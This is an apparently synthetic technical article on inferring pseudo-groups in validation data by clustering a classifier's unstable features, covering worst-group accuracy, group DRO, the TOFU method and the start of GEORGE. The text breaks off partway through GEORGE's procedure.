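# Inferring groups in validation data by clustering a model's unstable features, and how accurate those groups are

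## Why validation data needs groups, and what it means for inferred groups to be accurate

A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes, such as the kind of bird in a photograph. Developers train it on labelled examples and then check it on examples they held back, called validation data. They also use the validation data for model selection, which means choosing the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the training checkpoint that give the best score. The usual score is average accuracy, the share of all validation examples that the classifier gets right.

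A classifier can do well on average and still get most members of a small group wrong. To find such a failure, someone normally has to label the groups in the validation data by hand, which costs money and requires knowing in advance which groups matter. Researchers have therefore tried sorting the validation examples into clusters with an algorithm and using the lowest accuracy in any cluster as a proxy for the lowest accuracy in any real group. How far to trust this proxy depends on how accurate the inferred groups are, and "accurate" can mean at least three different things.

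### Unstable features and average accuracy

These failures come from unstable features (most papers call them "spurious"), whose relation to the class label changes between settings. The background of a bird photograph is unstable because ducks usually, but not always, appear on water. The bird's shape is stable because it separates waterbirds from landbirds in any setting. Unstable features can do more harm in medicine. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there.

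Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. This objective does not distinguish stable features from unstable ones, and neural networks tend to pick up whichever is easier to fit. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) show this with synthetic data in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. The data has a stable feature that matches the label perfectly, an unstable feature that correlates with the label at 0.8, and 1,200 features of pure noise. They scaled the unstable feature to four times the size of the stable one so that a model would learn it faster. Standard training produced a classifier that used the unstable feature for the majority of each class and memorised the exceptions through the noise. The classifier did badly on new exceptions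 because memorised noise does not help with new examples.

Two image datasets recur throughout this research. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set they placed 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. They also set up a task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in which the classifier has to tell blond hair from other hair and the unstable feature is gender. A group is the set of examples that share a class label and a value of the other attribute, so each dataset has four. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give the training counts:

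| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

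Waterbirds on land (56 of 4,795 images) and blond men (1,387 of 162,770) are minority groups: they are rare in training, and the unstable feature does not have its usual relationship to the label. On data with these proportions, a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Much the same is true of the average loss that training minimises. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) notes that a decision boundary can be on the wrong side of the rare subclasses and still attain a low average loss.

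The standard measure of the problem, which the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines formally, is worst-group accuracy, the minimum over all groups of the accuracy within the group:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \frac{\text{correct predictions in } g}{\text{examples in } g}$$

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, standard training reached 97.0% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 63.7% on the worst group. On CelebA, average accuracy was 94.9% and worst-group accuracy was 47.8%.

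They compared this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss and n_g for the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and strong regularisation, meaning a heavy penalty on large parameters or stopping training early. With ordinary settings, the network fitted practically every CelebA training image under either objective. This left no loss to reduce in any group, and worst-group accuracy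 was 41.1% under both objectives.

### Why model selection needs group labels

Group DRO's gains came with a drop in average accuracy, to 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.9% on CelebA. Average accuracy therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order on both datasets. A developer who used it to select a model on Waterbirds would choose the standard one, which misclassifies more than a third of the examples in its worst group.

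Methods that train without group labels still depend on them for validation. *Just Train Twice* (2021), one of the best known, trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, then trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. Someone still has to choose how long to train the first model and how much weight to add. Tuning these choices for worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data gave 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 81.1% on that of CelebA. Tuning them for average accuracy gave worst-group accuracies of 62.5% and 40.6%. Two rival methods fell by similar or larger amounts on at least one of the datasets. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker regularisation and longer training, under which a network can memorise its minority examples.

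Idrissi and colleagues compared the use of group labels in training and in validation, with seven methods on four datasets. The best method without group labels in training averaged 76.2% worst-group accuracy, and the best method with them averaged 80.5%, about four points higher. Removing the group labels from the validation data lowered every method's worst-group accuracy by between 10.4 and 24.4 points. If a developer can label only one of the two sets, these results are a strong reason to choose the validation set.

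One exception is the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), which reached 89.3% on the worst group of Waterbirds with no group labels in training or validation, using mean validation accuracy for selection, compared with 90.9% with group labels. The dataset probably explains part of this result. Sagawa and colleagues gave the Waterbirds validation and test sets equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class, so average validation accuracy gives minority photographs a lot of weight. They warn that an ordinary validation set, split off at random from the training data, would not be balanced this way. The results in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) are consistent with this explanation. Its method scored 90.6% on Waterbirds whether the researchers picked checkpoints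 by average accuracy or with human group labels. On CelebA, where blond men are as rare in validation as in training, picking by average accuracy lowered its score from 88.0% to 81.1%. Balance cannot be the full explanation, though, since Just Train Twice lost 24 points on Waterbirds.

Group labels are also not enough if the validation set has too few minority examples. If the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images had followed the training proportions, about 14 would have shown waterbirds on land. A group accuracy of 60% measured on 14 images has a standard error of about 13 points. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the skew in their validation data and found that having so few minority examples made model selection unreliable. With the balanced Waterbirds set, *Just Train Twice* lost no accuracy when it used only 119 labelled validation images (86.9%), but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

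A developer with no group labels can use the class labels to select a model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that selecting by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any class, was surprisingly effective. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the same rule where group labels are missing. Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, instead infer subsets of the data in which the link between feature and label differs, and select by the lowest accuracy among the subsets. Groups that an algorithm infers like this, without labels for the attribute, are pseudo-groups, and the lowest accuracy among them is the pseudo-worst-group accuracy.

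### Clusters and how to compare them with groups

Most methods find pseudo-groups by clustering, and the simplest clustering algorithm is k-means. Its inputs are each example as a list of numbers, such as the activations in a network's last hidden layer, and the number of clusters, k, which the user chooses. It places k centres at random, assigns each example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This lowers the sum of squared distances between examples and their centres. Because the sum runs over all examples, placing a centre on a handful of unusual ones often lowers it less than splitting a large cluster in two. k-means can therefore miss small clusters, which is usually where the failures are. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) found in *No Subclass Left Behind*, which introduced the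 clustering method GEORGE, that this often happened even when the small clusters were well separated.

Where annotated groups exist, researchers can check the clusters against them. Cluster precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to a given group, and cluster recall is the share of that group that falls in the cluster. The two can differ widely. By the same measures, the set of examples that the first model in *Just Train Twice* misclassified on Waterbirds had 87.5% recall for the worst group but only 19.1% precision.

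Other measures score a whole clustering at once. Homogeneity is 1 when each cluster holds members of one group only, and completeness is 1 when each group sits inside one cluster. With H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, G for the group and C for the cluster of a random example,

$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(G \mid C)}{H(G)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid G)}{H(C)}$$

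and the V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two. All of these need group labels. The silhouette score does not. For one example, let a be the mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and b the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster; the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over examples. A high score means that the clusters lie well apart. They may lie apart because of something that has no bearing on the classifier's mistakes, such as the brightness of the image.

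### Dilution

Cluster precision has a direct effect on the accuracy that a cluster displays. Take a cluster of n examples with precision p for some minority group. It holds pn minority examples and (1 − p)n others. If the classifier is right on a fraction A_min of the minority examples and A_rest of the others, it gets pnA_min + (1 − p)nA_rest examples right, and dividing by n gives

$$A_{\text{cluster}} = p\,A_{\min} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{rest}}$$

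The cluster therefore overstates the minority accuracy by (1 − p)(A_rest − A_min).

Suppose a class has 475 majority examples, on which the classifier is 98% accurate, and 25 minority examples, on which it is 40% accurate. Its average accuracy on the class is 95.1%, which hides the low accuracy on the minority. Suppose a clustering algorithm then puts 24 of the minority examples in one cluster with 48 majority examples, and the rest of the class in another. The first cluster has 96% recall for the minority and a precision of one third, nearly seven times the minority's share of the class. If its examples are typical of their groups, the classifier's accuracy on it is a third of 40% plus two thirds of 98%, or 78.7%. A developer who compared this with 97.9% on the other cluster would see that something was wrong, but would overestimate accuracy on the minority by almost 39 points. Precision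 would have to exceed 91% to bring that error below 5 points.

The same formula applies to worst-class accuracy, because a class is a very impure cluster. In the example, the class has a precision of 5% for the minority group, which gives the reassuringly high accuracy of 95.1%.

The assumption that clustered examples are typical of their groups may be wrong. Majority examples that land in a cluster with the minority may well be unusual, and the classifier may do worse on them than on the majority as a whole. In that case A_rest is below 98%, which lowers the cluster's accuracy, perhaps even below the true minority accuracy. A pseudo-worst-group accuracy can therefore be too low as well as too high.

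### Three senses of accuracy

The claim that inferred groups are accurate can mean three things. It can mean that the groups match the annotated ones, as measured by precision and recall or by V-measure. It can also mean that the pseudo-worst-group accuracy is close to the true worst-group accuracy, or only that both accuracies rank models in the same order. Someone deciding whether a classifier is safe to deploy needs a close estimate of the true worst-group accuracy, while model selection needs only the correct ranking. Groups that closely match the annotated ones would be useful for finding out what the failing examples have in common.

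A perfect match guarantees the other two, apart from sampling noise, but an imperfect match guarantees little. The worked example has 96% recall, yet its level is 39 points off. Its V-measure is only 0.30 because the majority examples are split between the clusters, so that score barely reflects the fact that almost every minority example is in one cluster. The mistake set in Just Train Twice is a more extreme case. It contains most of the worst group, but the first model's accuracy on it is zero by construction, whatever that model's accuracy on the real groups.

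The estimated accuracy can also be right when the cluster doesn't match the minority group. In the example above, a cluster of five minority examples and nothing else has a recall of only 20%, but its expected accuracy is 40%, the same as the minority's. With so few examples, its measured accuracy could differ a lot from that by chance. A cluster of blurred photographs might also have an accuracy of 40% by coincidence.

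Dilution can distort the estimates of worst-group accuracy without changing how models rank. If A_rest is the same for every model, the cluster's score rises and falls with A_min, so the ranking is correct even when every estimate is wrong. But methods such as group DRO tend to lower majority accuracy as they raise minority accuracy. Suppose a second model gets 60% of the minority and 85% of the majority right. Its worst-group accuracy is 20 points higher than the first model's, yet the cluster's score falls from 78.7% to 76.7%, so selection by pseudo-worst-group accuracy picks the wrong model. At a precision of one third, the cluster's score improves only if minority accuracy rises by more than two points for every point of accuracy lost on the cluster's other examples.

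On real data, inferred groups can also be accurate by one measure and inaccurate by another. Garg and colleagues form pseudo-groups by whether a briefly trained model classifies an example correctly, and they report all three kinds of evidence. On CelebA, the pseudo-group for hard blond examples contained 73.3% of the blond men. The pseudo-worst-group accuracy was 70.2% on validation data, while the true worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on test data, so the pseudo-groups appear to estimate the level poorly, even allowing for the different data. The ranking of training checkpoints was excellent, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between pseudo and true worst-group accuracy, where 1 means identical order.

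Garg and colleagues ran the same procedure on a digit task in which the classifier separates 0–4 from 5–9 and most of the 8s are missing from training. The pseudo-groups matched the true groups about as well as before, with 71.4% of the 8s in the hard pseudo-group, and the estimated worst-group accuracy was again some 16 points too low. However, the rank correlation between estimated and true worst-group accuracy was only 0.43. They attribute this to the 8s that ended up among the easy examples, but that explanation seems incomplete because a similar share of blond men were misassigned on CelebA. Standard training already reaches 93.9% on the worst group of the digit task, so true worst-group accuracy may vary too little between good checkpoints for a noisy proxy to rank them.

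Inferred groups can work well for model selection even when nobody has shown that they match the annotated groups. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* builds pseudo-groups by combining classes with automatically discovered visual concepts, and notes that these may not align with the annotated groups. On CelebA, choosing checkpoints by accuracy on the worst pseudo-group gave 89.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.0% using human labels, a difference within the spread between runs. On Waterbirds, the figures were 89.0% with pseudo-groups and 90.6% with human labels.

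## Clustering by unstable features learned on a related task: TOFU

Most methods for inferring groups use only data from the task at hand. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2022) introduces TOFU ("Transfer OF Unstable features"), which also uses data from a related task. TOFU learns the unstable features on a source task, where the developer has data from several settings, and then uses them to cluster the data of a target task, where the developer has only inputs and class labels. This works only if the two tasks share an unstable feature. For example, a classifier that separates camels from cows and one that separates sheep from antelopes may both rely on the desert or grass in the background. Bao and colleagues accept this restriction because inputs and labels alone do not determine which features are unstable.

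### Why inputs and labels are not enough

Suppose a dataset contains images of handwritten digits, and each digit usually has its own colour. The unstable feature is colour if the task is to recognise the digit, and the digit's shape if the task is to recognise the colour. An algorithm that always learns to ignore colour will do well on the first task and badly on the second.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a general version of this argument. They start with an example in which the label takes two values, and shape and colour each either match it or don't:

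| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Shape matches the label in 75% of the examples and colour in 85%. Two different processes could have produced this data. In the first, shape determines the label, apart from 25% noise, and colour then follows the label with a probability of 0.8 in one setting and 0.9 in another. In the second, colour determines the label, apart from 15% noise, and shape then follows the label with a probability of 0.8 in one setting and 0.7 in another. When equal amounts of data from the two settings are pooled, both processes give exactly the shares in the table. No calculation on the pooled data can distinguish them, so any rule for picking the stable feature will be wrong for one of them. The general theorem states that, for any such pooled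 dataset, some other process generates the same data but has different stable features, including some that were unstable in the original.

Lin and colleagues also built both versions as image datasets and trained several methods on them. EIIL, which divides the training data into artificial settings using a standard classifier's predictions, reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was stable but 17.8% when colour was stable. Standard training showed the opposite pattern, with 14.5% and 80.1%. Invariant risk minimisation, which uses the true setting of each example, did well on both (66.4% and 84.7%).

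Despite the theorem, inferring groups from inputs and labels can still work, but only under some further assumption, such as that standard training picks up the unstable feature more readily than the stable one. This assumption is reasonable for Waterbirds and CelebA. Where it fails, pseudo-groups can be worse for model selection than no groups at all. Suppose an algorithm clusters the validation images of each label by colour in the version where colour is stable. The images whose colour does not match their label are all noise, and the best possible classifier gets every one of them wrong, so its pseudo-worst-group accuracy is zero. A classifier that uses shape scores about 75% on every cluster and is selected instead, even though it will fail as soon as the link between shape and label changes.

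### Learning unstable features from mistakes

TOFU gets the missing information from the source task. The developer needs at least two environments for it, meaning datasets that come from different places, times or other circumstances, and the unstable feature has to correlate with the label more strongly in one than in another. Nobody has to know what the unstable feature is. The method has five steps:

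1. Train a separate classifier on each source environment.
2. Run each classifier on the other environments, and split the examples there into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a neural network, the unstable-feature representation, that turns each input into a list of numbers. Within each label, examples that a classifier got right should end up close to one another and far from those it got wrong.
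4. Apply this network to the training data of the target task, and run k-means separately on the examples of each label.
5. Train the target classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

*Predict then Interpolate* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021) introduced the idea of splitting one environment by the mistakes of a classifier trained on another, and illustrates it with a toy example. A stable feature matches the label 80% of the time in both environments. An unstable feature always matches the label in environment 1 and matches it 90% of the time in environment 2. A classifier trained on environment 1 learns to use only the unstable feature, since it is never wrong there. Its mistakes in environment 2 are therefore exactly the 10% of examples in which the unstable feature disagrees with the label. Among examples with label 1, the unstable feature is 1 in every correct prediction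 and 0 in every mistake, so the split recovers the feature's value without needing labels for it.

The third step turns these splits into a representation that also works on new data. It uses a triplet loss, which compares three batches of examples with the same label from the same environment. The classifier got two of the batches right, X₁ and X₂, and one wrong, X₃. With f for the representation and a bar for the mean over a batch, the loss is

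$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; \delta + \left\lVert \overline{f}(X_1) - \overline{f}(X_2) \right\rVert^2 - \left\lVert \overline{f}(X_1) - \overline{f}(X_3) \right\rVert^2\right)$$

Training pulls the correct batches together and pushes the mistakes away until the squared distance from X₁ to the mistakes is at least δ greater than the squared distance from X₁ to the other correct batch, at which point the loss is zero. Bao and colleagues set δ to 0.3.

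Bao and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler method, training a robust classifier on the source task and reusing its features on the target task, but it worked badly. On coloured digits, a robust classifier for odd digits reached 70.9% on its own task, but a classifier for even digits built on its features reached only 14.4%. The source classifier had learned not to use colour in its final decision, but its internal features still contained colour, and the new classifier used it.

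### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of the TOFU paper justifies the triplet loss. Let Z be the true value of the unstable features, which nobody observes. For examples with the same label, and for large enough batches, the theorem states that

$$\left\lVert \overline{Z}(X_1) - \overline{Z}(X_2) \right\rVert < \left\lVert \overline{Z}(X_1) - \overline{Z}(X_3) \right\rVert$$

almost surely. In other words, two batches of correct predictions resemble each other in their unstable features more than either resembles a batch of mistakes. The left side shrinks to zero as the batches grow, because both are samples from the same set. The right side approaches the difference between the average of Z among the correct predictions and its average among the mistakes. This difference is not zero because, as *Predict then Interpolate* shows, the correlation between the unstable feature and the label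 changes sign among the mistakes.

Bao and colleagues need several assumptions for this:

- The label has two values, and the unstable features are independent of the stable ones once the label is fixed.
- The source classifier has learned the exact probability of each label given the features in its environment.
- Labels and unstable features both follow a uniform distribution within the set of correct predictions and within the set of mistakes.
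- The unstable feature correlates positively with the label in both environments, and more strongly in the one on which the classifier trained.

Real data will rarely satisfy all of these assumptions. Classifiers also make mistakes because a photograph is blurred or a label is wrong, and a representation trained on such mistakes may partly encode blur or label noise. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem leaves out label noise, but point out that TOFU still worked on digits with added noise.

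With two environments, the last assumption limits the theorem to the classifier trained on the environment with the stronger correlation and run on the other. In the reverse case, *Predict then Interpolate* shows that the correlation stays positive among the mistakes, so they need not differ from the correct predictions in the way the theorem requires. TOFU trains on both cases anyway. This does no harm in the toy example, because the classifier trained on environment 2 also relies on the unstable feature and makes no mistakes in environment 1. On real data, training on both cases might teach the representation something about the stable features.

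The theorem is also limited to showing that the comparisons used in training point in the right direction. Experiments are needed to test whether the network then learns the right distances and whether k-means finds the annotated groups.

### Why each label needs its own clusters

TOFU separates examples by label both when it learns the representation and when it clusters. The toy example shows why the first separation is necessary. If batches mix both labels, the unstable feature averages 0.5 among the correct predictions, where it equals the label, and also among the mistakes, where it is the opposite of the label. This removes the difference that the triplet loss needs. When Bao and colleagues trained a representation on mixed batches, the resulting classifiers scored about 19% on coloured digits, compared with 67% to 69% for the full method. On beer reviews, their average accuracy was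 64%, compared with 77%.

The Waterbirds training set illustrates why it helps to cluster each label separately. Suppose the clusters separate water from land backgrounds perfectly but ignore the kind of bird. The water cluster then contains 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds. A classifier that used only the background would be 85% accurate on this cluster and 98% accurate on the land cluster, while misclassifying every bird in the two minority groups. If each label were clustered separately, the 184 landbirds on water would form their own cluster, and the classifier's accuracy on it would be 0%.

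### Selecting a model with the same representation

The representation can cluster both training and validation data. TOFU uses it to cluster the examples within each label of the target task's validation set, then scores the classifier on each cluster after every 100 training batches. Training stops when the worst cluster's score has not improved for 20 evaluations in a row. TOFU also uses this score to choose the learning rate and regularisation strength.

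In their implementation details, Bao and colleagues define the score as the lowest accuracy in any cluster, but in their analysis of hyperparameters they define it as the highest loss. The two can rank models differently, because the loss also depends on how confident the classifier is in its wrong answers. Only the lowest cluster accuracy could serve as an estimate of worst-group accuracy, and they do not report that estimate for any model. Their experiments therefore provide evidence about whether the clusters match the annotated groups and whether they rank models correctly, but not about how close the estimate is to the true worst-group accuracy.

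The validation data in these experiments had the same skew as the training data, as a developer's own validation data probably would. This makes the experiments a more realistic test than those that use the usual, balanced Waterbirds validation set.

### Results where the unstable feature is known

Bao and colleagues ran 12 transfers between pairs of tasks on four datasets. The digit tasks, one for odd digits and one for even, use five colours. The beer tasks are to predict from a review whether the writer liked the beer's look, aroma or palate. The researchers added an artificial word to these reviews that usually matches the label. The other datasets are medical abstracts, where the unstable feature is whether the abstract is about breast cancer, and bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. TOFU made two clusters per label in every transfer.

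They compared TOFU with an oracle that uses the true unstable feature to define the groups, in both training and validation. The table averages their results over the transfers on each dataset:

| Dataset | Transfers | Standard training | TOFU | Oracle | V-measure of TOFU's clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 2 | 11.0% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 0.79–0.80 |
| Beer reviews | 6 | 55.4% | 77.0% | 77.1% | 0.90–1.00 |
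| Medical abstracts | 2 | 75.5% | 80.7% | 81.6% | not reported |
| Birds | 2 | 78.5% | 96.1% | 96.3% | not reported |
| All | 12 | 55.2% | 79.3% | 79.6% | |

These are average accuracies on test data in which the unstable feature no longer has its usual relationship to the label. On the digits and beer reviews, most test examples would have been in a minority group during training, which is why standard training does so badly there. Because these are averages rather than worst-group accuracies, a model could fail on one group and still score well.

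The comparison with the oracle is the strongest evidence for the clusters. Both methods train with group DRO and select models by worst-group performance, but TOFU uses inferred groups and the oracle uses true ones. Their results differ by an average of 0.3 points, which suggests that errors in the clusters had almost no effect on performance in these experiments.

The comparison with the other methods is harder to interpret. The best of them, which trained one model jointly on both tasks, averaged 56.4%. Bao and colleagues had no groups for the target task with these methods, so they selected the models by average validation accuracy. Some of TOFU's 23-point lead may therefore come from better model selection rather than better training.

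The beer reviews are also nearly ideal for clustering, because the unstable feature is a single added word with two values and TOFU makes two clusters per label. Clustering mistakes still matter, though. Bao and colleagues tried an alternative representation that pulls together source examples with the same label and ignores differences between environments. Its clusters had V-measures of only 0.30 on three of the six beer transfers. On the transfer from even to odd digits, it reached 0.78, close to TOFU's 0.80, so finding colour there may not require TOFU's extra steps.

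### Two clusters for five colours

On the digits, the V-measures of about 0.80 make the clusters look worse than they are. Each label has images in five colours, but k-means forms only two clusters, so at best it can put the usual colour in one and the four rare colours in the other.

How high the homogeneity of such clusters can be depends on η, the share of images that have the usual colour for their label. The other four colours are equally common. Knowing the cluster tells us whether an image has the usual colour, which is worth h(η) bits of information, where

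$$h(\eta) = -\eta \log_2 \eta - (1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta)$$

For the share 1 − η of images in the other cluster, the choice between four equally likely colours remains open, which amounts to 2 bits each. The highest possible homogeneity is therefore

$$\frac{h(\eta)}{h(\eta) + 2(1-\eta)}$$

This is 0.72 / 1.12, or about 0.64, if η is 0.8, and 0.47 / 0.67, or about 0.70, if η is 0.9.

Bao and colleagues report a homogeneity of 0.68 for the even digits and 0.67 for the odd ones. These values would be impossible if the share η were 0.8, the value that their description of the data gives for the first environment, which is the only one that the target task uses. The description gives 0.9 for the second environment, but their table of correlations suggests that the two shares are swapped. With five classes, the correlation between colour and label is η − (1 − η)/4, or 0.75 at a share of 0.8 and 0.875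 at 0.9, and the table lists 0.87 for the first environment. The data they clustered almost certainly had a share of 0.9, and the clusters reached about 96% of the highest possible homogeneity. Completeness, which having too few clusters does not lower, was 0.95 for the even digits and 0.99 for the odd ones.

Merging the four rare colours did little harm here because a classifier that relies on colour fails similarly on all of them, so its accuracy on the merged cluster is close to its accuracy on each colour. If it had failed on only one of the four, its good accuracy on the other three would have raised the cluster's accuracy and obscured the failure.

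### CelebA, where many features are unstable

In a more realistic experiment, Bao and colleagues used CelebA without adding any unstable feature. The source task was to detect eyeglasses, with older and younger people as the two environments. The target task was to detect blond hair, with training and validation data from older people only. For each of 38 other attributes, such as gender or arched eyebrows, they split the test images into four groups by hair colour and that attribute, and measured worst-group accuracy.

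TOFU averaged 84.86% worst-group accuracy over the 38 attributes, compared with 66.80% for the best of the 15 other methods and 61.01% for standard training. GEORGE, which clusters a standard classifier's own features, averaged 63.34%. For gender alone, TOFU reached 66.67%, compared with 22.86% for standard training.

Some of these accuracies depend on very few images. For five attributes, including goatees and neckties, standard training scored 0% on the worst group, which suggests that each of those groups contained only a handful of faces. These five attributes account for about 11 points of the 24-point gap between TOFU and standard training. They matter less for the comparison with the best other method, which scored 0% on only one of them.

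The evidence that the clusters match annotated groups is much weaker than on the synthetic data. Bao and colleagues report that, among faces without blond hair, one gender made up 71% of one cluster and 85% of the other, a gap of 14 points. EIIL's inferred environments had a gap of only 2 points, so TOFU's clusters contain more information about gender, but perfect clusters would have a gap of 100 points. TOFU's proportions imply a homogeneity of only about 0.02 for gender, compared with at least 0.90 on the beer reviews. The gaps for arched eyebrows (12 points) and for faces labelled attractive (13 points) were similar.

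The paper also gives no such figures for faces with blond hair, a class that includes blond men, the minority group on which CelebA classifiers usually do poorly. The clusters may be better or worse there. TOFU may have improved accuracy on so many attributes because its clusters mix several of them and match none closely. Training and selecting with these clusters helped a lot in this experiment, but a developer would be badly mistaken to treat them as groups of men and women.

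### Does the validation score track robustness?

Bao and colleagues tested the validation score directly on CelebA. They trained TOFU with two learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, a form of regularisation. For each of the six settings, they report the loss on the worst validation cluster and the worst-group accuracy on test data, averaged over five runs.

| Loss on worst validation cluster | Worst-group accuracy on test data |
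|---|---|
| 0.3789 | 84.86% |
| 0.4001 | 78.03% |
| 0.4294 | 80.63% |
| 0.4478 | 74.32% |
| 0.4626 | 71.58% |
| 0.6234 | 70.92% |

Ranking the six settings by loss, lowest first, gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, highest first, except that the second and third settings swap places (rank correlation 0.94). Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would agree at least this well, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The choice of setting also mattered, as the best and worst settings were 14 points apart.

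This is good evidence that accuracy on the worst cluster can rank models even when the clusters match the annotated groups poorly, but it is narrow. All six settings come from one method on one dataset, and that method trains on clusters from the same representation that supplies the validation clusters. The result does not show that the score could compare TOFU with a different method. Bao and colleagues also do not report average validation accuracy for the six settings, so selecting by average accuracy might have picked the same setting. Even the worst setting beat the best competing method, 70.92% to 66.80%, so choosing good hyperparameters explains only part of TOFU's lead on CelebA, although all six settings used the clusters to decide when to stop training.

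Bao and colleagues also use the beer reviews to argue for the validation score. When TOFU transferred from the look task to the aroma task, it reached about 75%, as did the oracle. A classifier trained directly on the aroma task with *Predict then Interpolate*, using two environments, reached only about 68%. They attribute the difference to model selection, because they chose the second classifier by average validation accuracy.

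That may be right, but the two classifiers differ in more than the selection rule. They also learned from different data, and one minimised the worst loss over clusters while the other minimised it over the correct and incorrect predictions of other classifiers. Measuring how much the validation score contributes would require selecting twice from the same set of TOFU training runs, once by average accuracy and once by accuracy on the worst cluster.

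### What happens when the tasks share only part of the bias

TOFU can only find unstable features that affect the source task. Bao and colleagues call this a major limitation, and say that the method does not apply if the two tasks share no unstable features. They argue that many real tasks share them. For example, gender bias affects several kinds of language task, and the same geographical bias appears in several photo collections.

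Another experiment tested partial overlap between the source and target tasks. The target task was to distinguish the digits 6, 7 and 8, each of which usually had its own colour (red, blue or green). Each of three source tasks involved only two of these colours. Standard training scored 26.8% on the target task, which is worse than guessing, and the oracle scored 72.7%.

| Source tasks | TOFU's accuracy on the target task |
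|---|---|
| One colour pair | 49.8–57.8% |
| Two colour pairs | 52.9–53.4% |
| All three colour pairs | 72.3% |

Partial overlap still helped a lot, but it left TOFU 15 to 23 points below the oracle. Two source tasks were no better than one. If the source tasks contrast red with blue and red with green, training on them doesn't require the representation to separate blue from green.

This limitation is more serious for model selection than it appears from the accuracies. The validation clusters come from the same representation as the training clusters. If that representation does not separate blue from green, group DRO will not correct a classifier that confuses digits because of those colours, and no validation cluster will isolate the images the classifier gets wrong. The developer would see a good score on the worst cluster and no sign of the problem.

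Bao and Barzilay (2022) later developed a method that needs no source task. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* trains a network to divide a dataset into two parts, such that a classifier trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. It keeps the mix of labels similar in both parts and pushes their sizes towards a ratio of three to one, so that the classifier does not fail merely for lack of data. The network then divides the validation data too, and the selected model is the one whose lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and part is highest. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA without any group labels, within about six points of what group DRO achieves with them.

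Without a source task, however, the method has the problem Lin and colleagues identified. Bao and Barzilay warn that if some labels are wrong, the network can make the classifier fail by separating the correctly labelled examples from the mislabelled ones. Selecting a model by its accuracy on the mislabelled part would then favour a model that has learned the wrong labels.

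## Clustering the classifier's own features: GEORGE

TOFU needs a source task with data from several settings, which many developers don't have. GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2020, needs only the inputs and class labels of the task at hand. It trains a standard classifier, clusters the examples within each class by the classifier's learned features, and treats the clusters as groups. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that this can work only under some further assumption. GEORGE assumes that when a classifier fails on a group, that group is separated from the rest of its class in the classifier's feature space.

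Unlike Bao and colleagues, Sohoni and colleagues reported how close their lowest cluster accuracy came to the true worst-group accuracy. For a standard classifier, the lowest cluster accuracy was about 14 points too high on Waterbirds and about 16 points too high on CelebA, but it was still far closer to the true value than average accuracy was.

### How GEORGE builds its clusters

The procedure has six steps:

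1. Train a standard classifier, and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every example.
2. Reduce each example's activations to one or two numbers.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 10, and keep the clustering with the best silhouette score.
4. Split each cluster into five smaller ones, and keep those that are both tight enough and large enough.
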